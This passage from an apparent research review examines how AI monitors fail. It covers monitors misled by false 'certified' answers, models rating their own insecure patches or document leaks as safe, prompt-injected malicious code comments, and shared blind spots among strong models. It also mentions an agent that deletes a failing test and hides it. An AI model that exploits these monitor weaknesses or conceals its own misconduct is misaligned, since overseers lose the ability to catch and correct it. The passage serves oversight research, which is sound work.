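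Eight monitors then looked for the first false step in each solution. In one condition they saw only the question and the solution. In another they also saw the reference answer. The prompt described this answer as known to be correct and included a warning that a right answer does not prove the reasoning is sound. The table gives averages across the monitors.

| Measure | Without the reference answer | With the certified answer |
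|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Flawed solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Sound solutions flagged | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| First false step located exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |

When the prompt called the reference answer unverified, balanced accuracy was in between, at 71.2%. The certified answer helped monitors detect errors more than it helped them find where the reasoning went wrong. Monitors given the answer also placed more of their flags after the first false step, perhaps because they worked backwards from the conclusion.

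Much of the improvement in detection required no checking of the reasoning. A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference would score 88.8% on these solutions, better than the average monitor. The certified answer raised the catch rate by 30 points on solutions with a wrong final answer. On solutions with a right answer and a false step, the catch rate changed by -8 points (95% interval -20 to +3), so there is no evidence of a benefit.

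These 24 solutions are the closest match to an agent that produces an acceptable result in an unacceptable way, but they are a limited guide to misconduct because only two contained a false step that the argument depended on. In the others, the model corrected the error later, for example, or made it in a side remark.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false reference answers. For 82 solutions with a wrong final answer, they presented that answer as certified correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference had correctly identified the first false step. Monitors approved the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false one.

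When the researchers instead paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong "certified" answer, the flag rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a particular step of the reasoning rather than the final answer. A monitor that reaches a wrong answer on its own might find fault with sound work in the same way.

More capable monitors did much better when they worked without a reference. Anthropic's Fable 5 had an AUC of 0.90, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged almost everything and had an AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing. But a false reference still misled the capable monitors. Fable 5 caught 83% of the wrong solutions without a reference and 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%.

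A monitor can reasonably trust a reliable reference, but references can be wrong. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Other signs of success, such as a report that an agent's code passed its tests, might influence a monitor similarly, though the physics study did not test this.

Asking the monitor for its own verdict before showing it the answer helps only partly. In another condition, the monitors judged each solution without a reference, then saw the certified answer and could revise their verdicts. They located 41.8% of the first false steps, more than when they had the answer from the start. After seeing the answer, they flagged 94% of the flawed solutions they had initially passed that had a wrong final answer, but only 18% of those that had a right one. They also withdrew some correct flags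 once they saw that the final answer was right. A developer could prevent this by keeping every flag from the first reading, but would also keep that reading's false alarms.

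## Do models go easier on their own work?

Models often judge their own work more leniently than equally good work by others, but early studies overstated the effect. For monitoring, the risk is greatest when a model reviews an action in the same conversation where it took it. Models have rated such actions much safer than the same actions shown in a new conversation.

### Recognition and familiarity

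Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. Researchers had already noticed that models rate their own answers highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed self-recognition as a reason. They showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written. In their tests on summaries of news articles, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

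Later that year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text tends to be predictable to it. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model reading it. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity. If this is the cause, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own writing to favour it, and it would also favour text by other models that write similarly.

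### When the judge's own answers are better

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. In an example from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of comparisons, so Qwen had slightly underrated itself, although comparing its figure with Llama's alone would suggest mild self-preference.

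Researchers can separate quality from bias without a panel when answers are checkable. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding. More capable models favoured their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 between task accuracy and the rate of self-preference.

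The models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when only the other model was right, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. More capable models made this mistake more often, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge.

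Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge solved 950 of 1,000 such problems, and it prefers its own answer on 940 of those and on 43 of the 50 it got wrong. Its preference for its own answer is then correct about 96% of the time, but it has missed 86% of its own errors, and the second figure matters more for a monitor.

### Comparing judges with people

Most writing tasks have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then rated all the answers. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

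judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the answer is the judge's own) + d (if it comes from the same model family)

Here *a* measures how generous the judge is, *b* how closely it follows the human ratings, *c* its self-preference, and *d* its preference for related models. If *c* is 0.25, the judge scores its own answer 0.25 higher than an equally good answer from an unrelated model.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified. The older and weaker Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not.

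The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. An effect of that size could swap the ranks of two closely matched models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but would rarely change a verdict on a blatant violation. The results held when the researchers adjusted for answer length and when they replaced the human ratings with ratings from another family of models. But the human ratings were a noisy measure of quality. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If people overlooked real differences in quality, the statistical model could count those differences as bias.

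### The sceptics' control

A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again:

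self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On a reading test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers a 30% chance of winning, compared with about 37% for other models' wrong answers. Without that comparison, the 30% might look like bias.

Roytburg and colleagues used this control to repeat experiments from four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or a bias in the opposite direction. The paper describes its headline figure of 89.6% inconsistently, in the introduction as the share of self-preference that the control explains and in the abstract as the share that remains.

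The bias that remains after the control could arise even if the judge doesn't recognise its own text. The blind spot that led to the judge's wrong answer may also keep it from seeing the mistake, whereas another model's wrong answer may contain a different mistake that the judge can see.

### Accepting their own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then checked the wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts.

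Some verifiers are more lenient than others, and some models make more convincing mistakes, so the researchers adjusted for both. All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for their own. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

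There were no labels, so they could not have caused this. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the proposed answer, they repeated the original mistake, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. The verifiers probably accepted many of their own mistakes because they made the same mistakes again.

The verifiers also favoured their own correct answers, by 5 to 14 percentage points. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their preference for their own work was on average 7 points stronger when the answer was wrong. Without Gemma 4, that average difference falls to about 3 points. The evidence that verifiers favour their own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are especially lenient about their own mistakes.

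These errors can persist when a model uses its own verdicts to revise its work. After five rounds of checking and revision, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but accepted by the model.

### The same action in a different place

Tests of self-preference compare a monitor's ratings of different outputs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) instead had the monitor rate the same action at different places in the conversation. They call the resulting change in its verdict self-attribution bias. Differences in style or quality can't explain this change, because the action is the same.

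A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **New conversation:** the action appears in a user's message, and the monitor rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

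They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one task, the model wrote a patch, a change to a program's code, and rated how likely it was to be correct. Software tests showed whether the patch was correct. In another task, the model had followed instructions in a malicious comment hidden in the code and written an insecure patch. It then rated the patch's risk or decided whether to approve it. Other tasks involved phishing emails, fake security warnings and a simulated company whose email agent could leak confidential documents.

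When monitors rated their own patches for correctness, AUC fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.92 in the previous-turn setup and 0.89 in the same-turn setup. Ratings rose mainly for patches that failed the tests, so bad patches became harder to tell from good ones. If the ratings for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 95% of bad patches at an AUC of 0.99, but only 54% at 0.89.

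In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code, the bias did not change consistently. Chen, Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that longer reasoning made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Reasoning may help a model discover that an answer is wrong without making it more critical of an action it has already taken.

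Some safety researchers worry that a monitor might deliberately overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues found that a similar failure can happen without any such intent, so evidence that a model is not scheming doesn't show that it can safely monitor its own work. But they used short tasks and did not test agents that work through many steps.

### Why a monitor can pass its test and fail in use

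Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of transcripts, many of them produced by other models, and such a test can miss self-attribution bias. When the patches came from another model, AUC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements, so a developer would see no reason to avoid either.

Suppose the developer blocks any patch rated below 5, because bad patches in the test scored around 3. After deployment, the monitor reviews patches it has just written and gives the bad ones a 6, so they all get through even though the monitor passed its test.

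The paper is inconsistent about which model was the monitor in its comparison of a model's own patches with another model's, so a change of monitor could explain part of the difference. But it can't explain why monitors did worse on their own patches when those patches weren't shown in a new conversation. In tests with many pairs of models, the bias was also largest when a model monitored its own work.

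Tests on material from other sources can still reveal some of this leniency. The phishing emails and security warnings came from a fixed dataset, yet monitors rated some actions as less risky when the conversation presented those actions as their own. A more reliable test would have the model produce the actions and then monitor them in the setup the developer plans to use. This is hard to do for serious misbehaviour, because a model may rarely produce it during testing.

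### What a label does

Telling a monitor who wrote something affects its rating less than placing the text in the monitor's own earlier reply. When Khullar and colleagues told a monitor in a new conversation that an insecure patch was its own or another model's, its average rating usually changed by less than half a point out of 10.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that such labels do matter in a more subjective task. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, and repeated this for a total of 30 rounds. Because the sentences describing the elements were already written, the judges could not recognise a model by its writing style.

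Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other selections, even though they didn't know who had made them. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured itself most, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for quality and for each judge's strictness, the researchers still found a small self-preference, but it disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. A separate analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant effect.

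The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The true source of a selection had no significant effect on its score. Six judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and also lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

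These results may not conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues. In a follow-up test on research proposals, the label changed the overall score by only 0.2 points out of 10, which would fall within the half-point range in the code tests. Labels may also matter less when the work has a clear flaw, such as a security hole.

Chae and colleagues see their results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had recognisable habits of selection and its own choices should have been familiar to it. But the test is weak because all the models chose from the same sentences, so a given sentence would be equally predictable to a judge whichever model had chosen it.

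### Does the bias grow with capability?

Total self-preference often grows with capability, because stronger models write better answers. The evidence on undeserved self-preference is mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured it as how much more a judge favored its own answers than the panel did. This gap shrank with model size, from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

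Random guessing could produce much of this trend. A judge that guesses will pick its own answers half the time, so if they deserve to win only 8% of the time, the measured bias will be 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues' results for the same series of models on one set of open-ended tasks support this explanation.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
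|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model was close to guessing and showed no self-preference once the control was in place. The largest was much less likely to vote for its own answer when that answer was worse, but self-preference accounted for more than half of its remaining chance of doing so. In this series, more capable models were better judges overall but more biased towards their own answers.

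The pattern does not hold across developers. Jinming Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models judge pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

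LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 23 points less often than the baseline. A model's bias was not clearly linked to the quality of its answers or to its ability to recognise clearly better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a bias of 23 points, compared with 2 for an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3, but Gemma 3 27B was slightly less biased than Gemma 3 12B.

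The researchers counted two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other, but the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so the comparisons were less even than they may seem. The method also can't show whether a judge recognises its own answers or just prefers their style.

Self-attribution bias does not clearly grow with capability either. In Khullar and colleagues' simpler question-answering tests, smaller and open-weight models tended to show larger shifts. A developer should therefore remeasure both biases after each upgrade.

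### Hiding authorship

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. The monitor's prompt can also omit who produced the work. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the original conversation instead, because this is easier to build and can reuse computation the agent has already done.

Disguising the writing style can reduce self-preference further. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting would be riskier for a monitor, because it could remove evidence of misbehaviour from an agent's code or report.

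Asking narrower questions may also help. Jinming Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three judges improved much less on average.

Hiding authorship does not help when the monitor repeats the agent's mistake. Jin and colleagues' verifiers checked answers in new conversations, with no sign of who had written them, and still favoured their own errors. Having the verifiers solve each problem again and compare the results made this worse, because they usually reached the same wrong answer.

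A more targeted check did better. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail in a new conversation without seeing either answer. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40%, but the published figures imply that the share of correct answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%. Balanced accuracy rose from 56% to 61%, so much of the apparent gain came from rejecting more answers overall.

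## Do stronger models make the same mistakes as one another?

Different models make many of the same mistakes. In most comparisons of question answering and judging, more accurate models have more mistakes in common, so a strong monitor may catch fewer of a strong agent's errors than the monitor's accuracy suggests. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, and very little comes from agents carrying out tasks.

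### Why accuracy is not enough

A monitor can work out its own answer to a yes-or-no question and flag the agent's answer if the two differ. Such a monitor catches an error only when it is right and the agent is wrong. Its overall accuracy doesn't show how often that happens, because the agent got most of the questions right.

The rate at which the two models agree doesn't show it either, since two accurate models will agree often just by both being right. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used on image classifiers, corrects for this. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are independent, they are both right on a share a₁ × a₂ of the questions and both wrong on a share (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂). Those two shares add up to the chance agreement. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

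error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a score of 1 means they are always right or wrong together.

If two models are each 90% accurate, their chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They disagree on the other 9%. Because they are equally accurate, each is the only one wrong on half of those, or 4.5% of all questions. Each is wrong on 10% of all questions, so both are wrong on 5.5%.

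| Share of all questions | Independent mistakes | Error consistency of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Only the agent wrong (caught) | 9% | 4.5% |
| Only the monitor wrong (false alarm) | 9% | 4.5% |
| Both wrong (missed) | 1% | 5.5% |

Although the two monitors are equally accurate, the independent one misses 10% of the agent's errors, while the one that shares the agent's mistakes misses 55%. But it raises half as many false alarms, so a developer who mostly notices false alarms might well prefer it.

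### When accuracy outweighs independence

A more accurate monitor can still be the better choice even if it shares more mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When the error rates are equal, as in the example above, ρ equals error consistency. The next table applies the formula to an agent that is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions.

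| Monitor's accuracy | Error correlation | Agent's errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 0.1 | 32% | 19% |

Raising the monitor's accuracy from 90% to 95% cuts its misses by about a third if the correlation stays at 0.5. The much weaker monitor in the last row misses slightly fewer errors than the 95% monitor because its mistakes mostly differ from those of the model it monitors. However, it flags 14 times as many correct answers.

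Gorbett and colleagues found that more accurate judgments can reduce shared mistakes even when errors are no less correlated. They had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, and measured how often both accepted a false one. When they replaced the models' written verdicts with probes of their internal activations, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The correlation between errors did not fall (it went from 0.25 to 0.28), so the whole improvement came from the probes being more accurate.

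### How CAPA improves on error consistency

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) pointed out two weaknesses in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so if one model gives the first of two options 51% and another gives it 49%, the measure treats them as opposites even though they barely differ.

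Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, keeps the formula and changes what goes into it. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement becomes:

p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

Each p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if models spread their wrong answers evenly.

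Suppose two models fail on the same 40% of a set of four-option questions, but never choose the same wrong option. Their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is 0.32 if both are always fully confident. CAPA is more relevant to a monitor that compares its own answer with the agent's, because such a monitor would flag all of these errors.

### Judges favour models that err as they do

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. Nine open-weight judges, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing reference answers. The researchers also gave all the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

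Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was justified, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But every judge still showed a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama 3.1 70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

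Stronger judges were often less biased in this way. The adjusted correlation fell from 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one, and from 0.65 for the small Llama 3.1 judge to 0.45 for the large one, but it was 0.65 for both Gemma judges. These correlations are based on average scores across models, so they don't prove that a judge accepted the particular errors it would have made itself, though that is the natural explanation.

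Similarity also mattered when one model trained another. In weak-to-strong training, a strong student learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

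On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Part of that gain came from knowledge the students already had, which training brought out. To identify what came from the supervisors, the researchers trained another copy of each student on the correct labels. On questions that this copy still got wrong but the supervisor got right, the student trained by the supervisor was right 42.2% of the time, and it must have learned those answers from the supervisor. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student has less of this knowledge to pass on.

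### Similarity rises with capability

Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public leaderboard and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. They measured each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper for models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

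| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raises it from about 40% to 45%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture also agreed more, but accuracy was still linked to higher agreement after the researchers controlled for both. In a third test, which did not use multiple choice, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted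 30 jobs. Again, the more accurate models deviated from human ratings in more similar ways.

Kim and colleagues also used the strongest model from each company as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own. These judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, because a judge wrongly gives a point when both models give the same wrong answer and wrongly withholds one when the other model is right and the judge is wrong.

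Suppose the judge is 90% accurate. A model that is 70% accurate might share the judge's wrong answer on 5% of questions and be right on 2% where the judge is wrong, so the judge would score it at 73%. A model that is 95% accurate might share the judge's wrong answer on 3% and be right on 6% where the judge is wrong, so it would score 92%. A monitor like this judge would miss some of the weaker model's errors because it makes the same ones, and many of its flags on the stronger model would be its own mistakes.

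### What else could make strong models look alike?

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone produces shared errors. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 80% of the hard ones, with half the questions of each kind. Both are 90% accurate. Even if their mistakes on hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 2% of all questions, rather than the 1% expected from their accuracy alone, and error consistency is 0.11. A monitor misses shared errors whatever their cause, but when the cause is difficulty, a different model of similar ability would probably miss them too.

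Question difficulty does not fully explain why models fail together. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates each question's difficulty from the failures of all the other models, then counts joint failures beyond what that difficulty predicts. It gives most weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is most surprising. The study still found statistically significant dependence among 18 models from six families. This dependence correlated with judges approving too many wrong answers, at about 0.51 on a separate set of questions and 0.44 to 0.46 on a mathematics test.

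Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. The 33% baseline for Helm assumes that a model that misses the right answer picks among the other three at random. A strong model has usually ruled out the implausible options, so its remaining errors may be concentrated on the one plausible wrong answer. Kuai and colleagues also allowed for this by estimating each wrong option's appeal from the other models' choices, but they did not test whether the dependence grows with capability.

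Wrong answer keys are the most awkward problem for the capability trend. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, the source of Helm's questions, to an earlier re-check that had flagged 6.25% of them. If two models correctly answer 96% of yes-or-no questions and make their few mistakes independently, but the key is wrong on 6%, both will be marked wrong on most of that 6%. Each will appear about 90% accurate, and their error consistency will be about 0.55, although they share almost no real mistakes.

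Mistakes in the answer key have little effect on how similar weak models' errors appear, because weak models make so many real errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Faulty questions account for a much larger share of a strong model's few apparent errors, so some of the rise in error similarity with capability is probably an artefact, though it is unclear how much.

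### Has the trend held on current models?

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. The closest replication on recent models is *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which groups of judges chose the better of two responses. The study used 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The open-weight judges were small models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

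| Judges | Accuracy, RewardBench | Error correlation, RewardBench | Accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, error correlation rises with accuracy, as it did in 2025. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three frontier models from different companies again shared far more errors than the open-weight judges did, but they were only slightly more accurate. The Gemini models hardly differed from the open-weight ones. The three frontier models disagreed with the human labels on an average of 29% of the safety comparisons, and some of their shared errors may come from a common view that the labellers did not hold.

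The errors of frontier and open-weight judges were barely correlated on RewardBench (0.07). The formula above, applied to the average figures, gives a rough estimate of how each would perform as a monitor. One of the three frontier judges would miss about 60% of another's errors and wrongly dispute 3 or 4% of its correct choices. A small open-weight judge would miss only about 45% of a frontier judge's errors, but would dispute about a third of its correct choices. That is not much better than flipping a coin, which would miss half of the errors and dispute half of the correct choices.

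When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier judges barely changed. But they measured difficulty by the open-weight judges' errors, which have little in common with the frontier judges' errors, so the adjustment could not account for cases that only strong models find hard. They also tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of all labels at random, and the correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the open-weight judges, for which wrong labels matter least because those judges make so many errors.

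Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that models of quite different design can make the same errors. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. When one called Jev made its most confident errors, three recent language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. The more expensive model from each of the three judges' companies repeated those errors too. On most of the graded scales, though, Jev and the judges all gave lower scores than the human raters did. The raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the instructions, in which case some of the shared errors arose because all the models lacked the same information.

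Models also make the same mistakes on tasks other than multiple choice. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. That is only 17 problems, so the figure is imprecise, and a problem that every model misses is more likely than most to have a wrong answer in the key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting real events correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, the human figures come from other research, and forecasters who all expect the likelier outcome will all be wrong when it doesn't happen.

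The evidence that models agree more over time is weaker. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models' judgements about texts agreed more with each generation over two years. It describes the trend as only suggestive, because newer models also differ in scale and in whether their weights are public. Successive models that one company released within a few months showed no rise in agreement.

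Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, stress the differences that remain between models. On two hard tests, pairs of models with over 60% accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of questions. Their errors could still be strongly correlated, since these pairs disagreed less than independent models would. Two independent models that are each 70% accurate on ten-option questions would disagree on about half of them. But wherever a pair disagreed and one model was right, it could have corrected the other.

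The trend has held for recent models used as judges in the only study that directly compares strong and weak judges, but that study has just six frontier judges and a few hundred comparisons. There is much better evidence that judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

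### Agents at work

None of these studies measures whether a monitor misses the same things that an agent gets wrong over a long task. The nearest evidence is in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li had three fixed judges review software patches from 35 coding-agent submissions and used tests to establish which patches worked. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, even when Li compared agents on the same task. The result was the same in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, where the average rank correlation between capability and wrongly accepted patches was 0.94.

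This is consistent with strong models sharing blind spots, but there are other possible explanations. A strong agent's failed patch may be nearly right, or the judges may approve strong agents' work more readily in general, as Zhou and colleagues' verifiers did. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to have the judge attempt the agent's task itself and check whether it makes the same mistake.

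Comparisons of how agents fail don't settle whether stronger models make the same mistakes as one another. *CrossSWE* (2026), a test in which agents change several code repositories at once, sorted failures by cause. Inconsistency between repositories was the leading cause for all five models, at 44% of failures for the GPT model and 41% for Claude. But two models can share this weakness and still fail on different tasks, or notice each other's mistakes. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, GPT-5.5 failed most often by writing faulty code, while the weaker Kimi-K2.6 failed most often by not finding the right data. This is consistent with strong and weak models having different blind spots.

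Shared errors also matter more when the monitor is checking for honest mistakes, such as a security hole that neither model recognises, than when it is checking for deliberate misconduct. An agent that deletes a failing test and hides the fact has not made a mistake about what it did, so shared errors on question-answering tests are a poor guide to whether the monitor will notice. For misconduct, it may matter more whether the two models treat the same actions as acceptable, which these tests don't measure.

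### Estimating overlap without an answer key

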